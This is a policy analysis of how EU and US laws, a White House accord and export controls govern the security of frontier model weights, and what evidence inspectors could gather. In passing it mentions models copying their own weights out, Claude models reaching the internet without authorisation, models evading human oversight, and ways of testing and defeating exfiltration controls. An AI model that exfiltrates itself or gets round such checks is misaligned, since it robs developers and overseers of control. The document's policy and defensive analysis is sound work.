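A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to limit that freedom, and six companies have signed an agreement with the White House. How far each of these protects model weights depends on the kind of duty it imposes. Fire safety offers a simple comparison. A city could make the owner of a building publish a fire plan, require the owner to keep the building reasonably safe, or order the owner to install sprinklers. For model weights, the equivalents are:

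- a duty to disclose, under which a company must describe its security but decides how strong to make it
- a duty to be adequately secure, under which the law sets the result and the company chooses the means
- a named technical control, such as an air gap, which the company must install

Older laws mostly deal with the thief. American trade-secret law does give developers a reason to be careful, because it protects information only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A careless developer may therefore lose its case against the thief. But the law doesn't fine the developer, and it does nothing for other people harmed by the stolen model.

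### Europe's duty to be adequately secure

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes the most direct duty. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

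The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 does not mention weights, but Recital 115, in the Act's introduction, suggests securing them along with algorithms, servers and data sets. It also lists accidental leaks and model theft among the dangers to consider. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

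The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives "adequate" a more definite meaning. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show the Commission that they comply with Article 55, while other companies have to show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on weights, and Meta refused to sign.

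Under that commitment, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the signatory expects. A March 2025 draft set the minimum at RAND's SL3, but the final version specifies no RAND level. It also lets each signatory judge whether to expect an attack by a state.

An appendix lists controls for weights that the company has not published. Signatories are to:

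- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- control copying, with alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- use confidential computing where appropriate
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- review the software that can reach the weights and harden it, for example by limiting the rate of its output
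- run models inside sandboxes, to make it harder for them to copy themselves out

A signatory may replace any of these named technical controls with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a company whose chips did not support confidential computing could perhaps rely on tighter control of the server room, if it could show that the weights were just as safe while in use. A signatory may also phase the controls in as a model becomes more capable.

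The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. At the current pace of open-weight releases, the commitment might stop applying to a model within about a year of its release, which suits a rule meant to prevent misuse.

Anthropic signed the Code, under which a security goal should cover insider threats, but Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard leaves out insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic could argue that its rule requiring a second person's approval addresses many of these threats. The Commission would have to decide whether that is enough to meet the Code.

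The Code also requires signatories to report serious security breaches, expressly including the exfiltration of weights by a thief or by the model itself. The first report is due within five days.

The EU AI Act may have a gap for research models, because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the hacking in July 2026. If a company keeps such a model entirely to itself, Article 55 may not apply.

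### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". These practices must address tampering and unauthorised transfer by both insiders and outsiders.

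This is a duty to disclose a framework and then follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that nobody can read the weights without a colleague's permission, and an investigator finds 300 occasions when somebody did. The developer has broken its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. If a second developer promises only "industry-standard security", it would be hard to prove that it had broken its promise, even if its weights were less secure than the first developer's.

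Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise less. Under Meta's "commercially practicable" wording, for instance, a prosecutor would have to argue about what Meta could afford. Anthropic's named exclusions are more informative but have a similar legal effect, because a theft by an excluded insider would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers. But redaction is easiest to justify in the security sections, where outsiders most need the detail.

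The word "unreleased" could also be read in two ways. It might mean weights that the company has not given to the public, which would include those of nearly every model OpenAI or Anthropic sells online. Or it might mean the weights of models that are not yet on sale, which would exclude the copies serving customers. The first reading fits the grammar better, because "unreleased" describes the weights, and it also fits the purpose of preventing theft. A legislator copying the clause could remove the ambiguity by writing "weights that the developer has not made available for download".

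California's highest penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that these duties cover. A fine of this size would hardly affect a developer's decision about a security measure that costs $200 million a year, as in the earlier example. Bad publicity or an investigation might matter more.

New York nearly went further than California, with a duty to be adequately secure in the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group preferred this to California's approach because the state could bring a case against a company that failed to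 protect the public, whatever the company had written about itself.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's. For model weights, New York therefore requires developers to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

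Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, so some copies of the weights are on computers whose owner has no duty under the act for those copies. Anthropic says it binds its hosts by contract. A state that wanted direct authority over the hosts would have to name them in the law.

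### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and its list of subjects for the framework is almost identical, including the clause on unreleased weights. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Act, unlike the two earlier laws, requires an independent audit every year.

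The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. That year, large developers must begin filing a statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they are late. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. The clause on weights is part of the framework duty, so it also starts in 2028, although Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives 2027 as the year when developers must adopt safeguards for weights. The delay matters little for companies that already publish a framework under California's law.

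Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, though it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

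If the company kept proper records, an auditor would find the 300 unapproved accesses in the earlier example. The second developer's vague promise would be harder to audit. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements, and must assess its internal controls in detail. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the weights could withstand an attack by a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

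A developer that violates its own framework, skips the audit or fails to report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

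The Illinois General Assembly's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes the exfiltration of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition has the same condition. If a foreign agency copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the theft alone would not trigger the duty to report. If someone were hurt later, investigators might be unable to link the injury to the stolen copy. The European Code, by contrast, makes the exfiltration itself reportable.

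In other respects, the Illinois act goes further than Europe's. It covers a developer's frontier models even if they are not for sale, including research models above the threshold. The framework must address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

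The act could indirectly lead to stricter controls. A developer's framework has to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer that promised to follow a finished version of the SL5 standard would be legally required to do so, including its air gap requirement. The act doesn't require this promise, and the developer could later withdraw it without the state's approval, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

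### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The two-page document calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

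1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole arrangement.

None of the four layers expressly covers the theft of weights. The first mentions cybersecurity only as an area where a model might be dangerous, alongside biological and chemical threats. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording responds to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. It would cover a model that broke into the servers holding its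 own weights, but not a spy or a dishonest employee who did the same.

The signatories agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an outside auditor; announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
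| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Accord does not require the companies to include weight security in their minimum standards. If they did, an auditor could examine it. Stan also notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

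The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The document leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn its measures into law later. If they did so without adding anything, the law would cover how models behave and leave weight security to the states and the companies.

### Export licences as a second route

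The US government can also regulate model weights through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology to certain people or places. The government can attach conditions to a licence, so it could require particular safeguards without a new AI security law.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule created an export category for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending them abroad would generally have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

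The framework combined the licence requirement with security conditions. Operators that wanted general approval for data centres abroad had to meet rules on physical security, staff and computer systems, including the US government's "High" baseline for cloud services, which takes its controls from NIST SP 800-53. These rules were much more specific than the duties in the state laws, and a company could not satisfy them by publishing a description of its existing practices.

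The rule never came fully into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule divided countries into tiers.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the same department told a single developer, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic published a statement about the directive, and Bloomberg printed the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at login, so it switched off both models for all customers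 worldwide. A later version, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available.

The directive treated use of the models as an export, even though customers receive only answers and the weights stay on the servers. Whether export law extends that far is a separate legal question. For weight security, the episode mainly shows how quickly the government can act. It took two leading models off the market with a letter, whereas the Illinois legislature gave developers almost eighteen months to publish a framework. But the letter, as Khawam describes it, controlled who could use the models and set no requirements for how Anthropic protects the weights.

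Export law is also limited as a way to require security. A developer that keeps its weights in the United States and gives only Americans access to them does not need a licence, so the government cannot require security measures as a licence condition. A foreign hacker who copies the weights does, in a sense, export them, but without seeking a licence. Deliberate violations carry penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, which do much more to deter companies and employees from handing over weights than to encourage companies to build stronger defences.

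Licence conditions would work best for copies that a developer wants to place abroad, such as in a foreign data centre serving local customers. The government could refuse a licence unless the company agreed to use an enclave, an output limit or a particular type of chip. It would need another law to impose such requirements on a copy kept in a laboratory in California.

### Does any of them require an air gap or an output limit?

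No law or agreement now in force requires an air gap, and none sets a binding limit on output. The table sorts laws and agreements by what they require for weight security.

| Instrument | Kind of duty | Applies from | Highest penalty | Air gap? | Output limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate security | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | No |
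| EU Code of Practice | Adequate security, with named controls that signatories may replace | August 2025, for signatories | None of its own | No | Suggested, without a figure |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping to what the company discloses | January 2026 | $1 million | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | As in California, with a yearly audit | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
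| White House Accord | None specific to weights | First deadlines in December 2026 | None | No | No |
| Export directive to Anthropic | Licence for foreign users | June 2026 | Export-control penalties | No | No |

The January 2025 export rule would have added named controls for some data centres abroad, had it survived.

The European Code comes closest to setting an output limit, but it suggests rate limiting only as an example of how to harden the software around the weights, and it gives no number. A signatory could set a cap far too high to stop a theft and still say that it had followed the suggestion. RAND's proposals, by contrast, tie the limit to the size of the model.

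Of these instruments, Article 55 could most easily become a requirement for isolation, because what counts as "adequate" protection depends on the danger. If the Commission concluded that no internet-connected system could adequately protect a particular model, it could demand stronger protection without an amendment to the Act. But a company that had followed the Code would have a good defence, since the Commission endorsed the Code and the Code does not require an air gap.

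## What evidence would show that a developer complies?

No law in force caps how much data may leave the servers that hold a model's weights, so no developer has had to prove that it meets such a cap. Suppose a law required the weights of a one-terabyte model to stay in an enclave whose connections together let out no more than one gigabyte a year. An inspector would need to know that no copy exists outside the enclave, that data can leave only through the known connections, and that the total stays under the cap. The inspector can measure the total, but it is much harder to prove that there is no stray copy or forgotten cable, because the inspector can only search and report finding nothing.

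The inspector could ask for eight kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | How long it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | The listed copies are where the company recorded them | That no unlisted copy exists | Until someone makes or moves a copy |
| Network diagrams | How engineers meant to connect the systems | That anyone built them that way | Until the next change to the network |
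| Physical inspection | Which cables and devices were there that day | What a chip does inside, or what happens after the visit | Until someone next works in the room |
| Configuration records | The software and settings match an approved version | That the approved version has no flaws | Until the next update, often within days |
| Measured throughput | How much data left through the measured connections | That nothing left another way, or that more could not leave tomorrow | Permanent for the past, no guarantee for the future |
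| Exfiltration tests | Whether these testers could get data out | That a better attacker would fail | Until the system changes or attackers improve |
| Access logs | What each account did, where the system recorded it | Who was using the account, or what went unrecorded | As long as the company keeps them |
| Hardware attestation | A chip with a genuine key reported approved software | That the software is safe, or that nobody has stolen the key | Until the chip restarts or its software changes |

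### Looking for copies that are not on the list

An inspector can check that an inventory is accurate by picking entries from it and finding each copy. To test whether the inventory is complete, the inspector can pick machines and search them for weights. Completeness matters more, because a thief needs only one forgotten copy.

Random checks are a poor way to find an unlisted copy of the weights. If 5 of a company's 10,000 servers each held one and the inspector searched 500 servers at random, the chance of finding at least one copy would be about 23 per cent. The company would do better to search every machine automatically, which RAND suggests at SL2 for companies that don't completely block unauthorised copying. The inspector could then place a dummy file on a few machines and see whether the search finds it. Even a good search covers only machines that the company knows about and controls,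 so it would not have found the copy of Mistral's model that a customer's employee leaked.

An easier check is to compare the inventory with the approval records that SL3 requires for every new copy of the weights. An inspector may find a copy that nobody approved, or an approved copy that nobody listed, without searching any servers. The inventory would also have to include portable drives, because the SL5 draft has companies use them to carry models between enclaves.

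### Following the cables

A network diagram is the quickest way to spot an indirect route to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but an accurate diagram would have shown that a shared package service linked them to the internet.

Engineers can also be wrong about what they have built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which a faulty test set-up left Claude models connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A diagram of the intended set-up would have shown an isolated network.

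The inspector therefore has to compare the diagram with the building. A large computing cluster has too many cables to trace, but only those that cross the enclave's boundary matter for the sample rule. If the law kept the number of crossings small, an inspector could check every one. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would help the next inspector tell whether anyone had opened a cabinet since the last visit. An inspector can also easily confirm on a visit that staff sweep the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month, which RAND calls for at SL3, and that they have removed or disabled wireless parts and USB ports, which it calls for at SL4.

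What happens inside a chip is not visible from the outside, so Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that each chip produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned software, and that the rest of the server cannot read its protected memory. An inspector could ask for the results or repeat the tests on a few chips.

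RAND recommends that companies keep a "gold image", a protected reference copy of every program that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compare the programs in use with it. A mismatch may mean that an intruder has changed something or that an employee has made a mistake, and RAND wants both corrected. An inspector who kept a digital fingerprint of the gold image from the last visit could also tell whether the company had changed the gold image itself.

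These records go out of date quickly because RAND's SL3 requires critical security updates within seven days on the systems that serve customers. A configuration record from last month may describe software that the company has already replaced. A regulator would learn little about current settings from a yearly audit unless the company also ran the comparison continuously and kept the results.

### Measuring what leaves

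Suppose the company's records show that the enclave has let out only two megabytes a day since January. The company has complied so far, but if the enclave is connected by an ordinary office network cable, which carries one gigabit per second, an intruder could exceed the sample rule's yearly cap within eight seconds.

If a rule caps how fast data can leave, testing a physical limit on the connection gives better evidence of compliance than months of low traffic readings. A connection that physically cannot carry more than 250 bits per second, for example, would need a little over a year to transmit one gigabyte. An inspector can test this limit in minutes by sending data as fast as the connection allows. The result holds until somebody replaces the equipment or adds a way around it, whether or not anyone monitors the traffic.

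The inspector still has to add up the limits on all the connections, because ten connections, each limited to 250 bits per second, could together let out almost ten gigabytes a year. Meters on cables also don't measure data carried out on a drive, so the company would need a separate record of drives and discs, with their capacity and who approved each one.

### Reading the logs

Access logs are most useful for finding out what went wrong after a breach. They show which account was used but not who used it, so a thief with an employee's password looks like the employee. Since intruders often try to erase their tracks, RAND asks for logs that users can add to but not edit, starting at SL2.

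Even a company that wants to find incidents in its logs can miss them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents of unauthorised internet access after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

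The gap was discovered because outsiders were about to look at the records. An inspector should therefore ask how the company knows it has collected all the relevant logs before asking what is in them. A law would also need to specify how long companies must keep their logs. According to RAND, most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If a company deletes its logs after ninety days, it may have no record of how such an intruder got in or what they took.

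### Evidence that a computer can check

Checking most of this evidence requires a site visit or a person's judgement, but another computer can check a chip's signed attestation in moments, as often as a regulator likes.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. This open standard uses attestation to decide which machines may decrypt a model's weights. It is for cases where a developer has to run its model on a customer's servers, with only a contract to protect the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer signs a list of conditions that the servers must meet. When the servers are about to start the model, they request a one-time challenge from a program called a key broker. Their processors, and the AI chips if the conditions require it,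 sign a reply that includes a measurement of the software they are running. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, recent and not revoked. It sends a decryption key only if everything matches the developer's conditions, and only the measured software can open that key.

The one-time challenge stops anyone from reusing an old attestation, which solves much of the problem of stale evidence. For the sample rule, an inspector could ask for records of every machine that received a key and compare them with the inventory of copies. But OPAQUE designed the standard to protect a developer from its customers, and the developer chooses the conditions for releasing a key. A developer trying to mislead a regulator could approve insecure servers, and the broker would release the key to them under those conditions. A law would have to set the conditions itself or let the regulator approve them.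 Attestation also doesn't measure how much data leaves a machine after it decrypts the weights, so the inspector would still have to test the output cap.

The public demonstration proves less than its results suggest, because it runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence instead of real attestations and a placeholder for the key. Ninety-one automated checks confirm that the standard's logic works as written, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but a developer would still need to test the machines it planned to use.

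A valid signature also doesn't show whether someone has stolen the signing key. A thief who extracted the key could make an unapproved machine look approved to the broker. Researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Physical inspection is therefore still necessary, even when the digital evidence is perfect.

### Trying to get data out

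The most direct way to check an enclave is to have authorised testers try to get data out of it. NIST SP 800-53 includes this in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft. The control requires an organisation to prevent both deliberate and accidental exfiltration of information, and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses.

The first part of SC-7(10), which requires a company to prevent exfiltration, is absolute, and no amount of evidence could show that a company will always meet it. The second part requires exfiltration tests, and an inspector can check their dates, methods and results. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how often to test. The SL5 draft fills in many of NIST's other blanks but doesn't set this frequency, so a company that tested once every five years could say that it had followed the text.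 A law that borrowed SC-7(10) would need to set the frequency. It should also specify what a company must do when testers succeed, for instance fix the weakness and repeat the test within a month.

RAND asks for two kinds of test at SL4. In automated tests, software inside the protected area continually checks that the isolation still holds. This helps catch ordinary mistakes, such as a new connection that someone forgot to close. In manual tests, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for unanticipated ways out, so that the company can close them.

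Both kinds of test start with the tester already past the other defences, so they show whether the enclave and its output cap would hold, but not how hard it is to break in. Testers can use dummy data so that a successful extraction does not release the real weights. Since the sample rule allows some output, to succeed they would have to get out more than the cap allows or find a route whose output the company does not count.

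A run of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a team makes thirty independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, this would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But if each had a 2 per cent chance, it would happen more than half the time. An attacker with that same 2 per cent chance per attempt who could try a hundred times would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

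The calculation also assumes that the attacker is no better than the testers. As AI models get better at hacking, last year's result may be out of date even if the company has changed nothing.

### Passing a checklist and stopping an attacker

An auditor can confirm that a developer has the measures a rule requires without showing that they would stop a particular attacker. RAND makes this distinction when it warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It describes each list as the estimated minimum for its level, so a company that lacks many of the SL3 measures is probably not at SL3, and one that has them all may still fall short.

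Thieves can choose among separate routes, so a company might have 95 of 100 required measures and still lose its weights because it lacks one of the other five. RAND stresses that better protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against bribery or a break-in. It also warns that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses. A security team with a limited budget may spend it on the item an auditor will check next month instead of the weakness that worries the team most.

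The lists are also less certain at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so having every SL2 measure in place is fairly good evidence of protection against the attackers SL2 should stop. But they disagreed about SL4 and SL5, so a completed checklist at those levels would be weak evidence. RAND gives the example of US critical infrastructure, which American intelligence agencies believe several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt despite existing security requirements.

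A regulator can get better evidence by asking for tests against a defined attacker. At SL3, RAND calls for a well-funded outside team of elite testers who receive the system's design, its code and an employee's login details. At SL4, the team must also have experience of dealing with foreign intelligence services. A legislator would learn more from a finding that this team, with an employee's password and the source code, could not exceed the cap in three months than from a percentage of measures in place.

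RAND's method requires each of SL4's four security layers to hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails. This is stricter than checking whether testers can reach the weights, because a company with three sound layers and one broken one would fail even though its weights were never in immediate danger.

No affordable test can imitate the state operations that SL5 is meant to stop, so a regulator assessing SL5 compliance would have to rely on the facility's design, the quality of its construction and expert judgement. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own certification of its protected rooms gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

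### The inspector as a security risk

A developer that lets inspectors in also gives thieves more people to bribe, impersonate or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines this problem for outside organisations that test AI models. It draws on three workshops held in late 2025 and on 39 experts in all, including staff from AI companies. Google supported the project.

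The paper describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, while evaluators lack the information to do their job properly. To help resolve it, the paper identifies seven categories of risk, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists. It rates how severe each risk would be under six types of access, from asking the model questions to examining its internal workings or the computers it runs on. The recommended controls follow familiar principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for a limited time, and the paper assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

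An inspector checking compliance with the sample rule would need less access to the model than many safety researchers do. A researcher studying how a model reasons may need its weights, but an inspector checking an output cap needs to see only cables, records and test results. A company employee could run the searches while the inspector watched, and the inspector could work on the company's computers and take no devices in or out.

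The inspector's findings would still be valuable to a thief, because the network diagram, the list of copies and the weaknesses that testers found are together close to a plan for stealing the weights. An inspector who visited several developers would have such findings on each of them. A ban on taking notes, which the Illinois law allows, protects the documents but makes it harder for the auditor to compare this year's evidence with last year's. The inspector could instead leave the notes in a sealed store at the developer's site.

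Hurel and colleagues do not cover access by government regulators and law enforcement, so a government would have to write its own rules for it. Limits on that access are at least as important as limits on private evaluators' access, because an official with legal powers might be able to demand more.

### What the public version leaves out

Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it can give readers of a public report a better impression of a company than an inspector would get. For METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They reviewed the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence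 suggested.

They still thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited, but they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives less than a page of that section to the security of model weights, too little to check the sample rule even if nothing were missing.

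Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's document and could not examine the systems it described. Anthropic also had the right to remove passages or block publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

METR has since obtained better terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. They work on company hardware, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement is voluntary, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

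METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on the private version of the report and much other internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from this review too, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

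The November terms would suit an inspection of weight security, although neither review was one. An inspector checking compliance with the sample rule could publish whether the enclave met its cap and whether testers had managed to exceed it, while keeping the network diagram secret. If the inspector also had to state whether any withheld fact weakened those conclusions, a company could not use a redaction to hide a serious exception.

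## Who would inspect and enforce, and what do other industries show?

An inspector of weight security would need an employer, a legal right to enter the building and a way to make the company fix any problems found. Other industries have already had to arrange these. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how American regulators and industry bodies enforce security rules, and uses the results to sketch four options for AI.

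Mitch and colleagues at RAND say they reviewed seven regimes, though their list has eight: nuclear power, chemical plants, electricity, health records, payment cards, government cloud services and two sets of rules for government contractors. They also read the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security profession between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked for AI developers at the time, and some officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. There is also little public data on how secure companies are under each regime, so the researchers could not tell which regime works best, and their ratings of the four options are therefore informed opinion.

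### What a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime, and more gaps in security where one of them was weak:

- leadership with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet the requirements
- penalties or rewards large enough to change what companies do

Electricity and health care both show how enforcement can fall short. For years, an industry body ran voluntary standards for the electricity grid that some companies did not fully follow. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the body power to impose penalties. In health care, the number of federal investigators enforcing the rules on patient records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point there were 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about 17,000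 per investigator.

Rules can also go out of date or lapse. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The law behind the chemical plant security standards expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. AI changes much faster than chemical plants, so a law on weights would need to require someone to revise its technical rules often.

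At first, the health regulator relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

Regulators usually give a company time to correct a fault and punish it only if the fault is serious, deliberate or repeated. This suits most industries, but someone could steal a model's weights while the developer was still fixing the fault. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to order an immediate fix, or to have the weights taken offline until the developer had made one.

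### RAND's four options

The table gives the ratings by Mitch and colleagues for each option, with the inspector and the heaviest penalty.

| Option | Who inspects | Heaviest penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A federal institute, helped by government penetration testers | Large fines; a halt to training or release | High | High | Heavy |
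| Authorisation for federal use | Private assessors, under a federal office | Loss of federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Private auditors, under an industry consortium | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low | Light |

**Government-enforced standards** would need an act of Congress to turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator, under a five-member board whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A developer would register its model and submit a security plan. The regulator would review the plan, inspect the site and keep auditing it. Developers of the most powerful models would also face penetration tests by the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and have to report serious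 incidents within 72 hours.

A developer that failed an inspection might get 30 days to fix a critical fault or 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of yearly revenue. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. A fine of that size is far more than the $1 million maximum in California's law, and would at least match the cost of an expensive security measure. A halt to training would probably worry a company racing its competitors even more.

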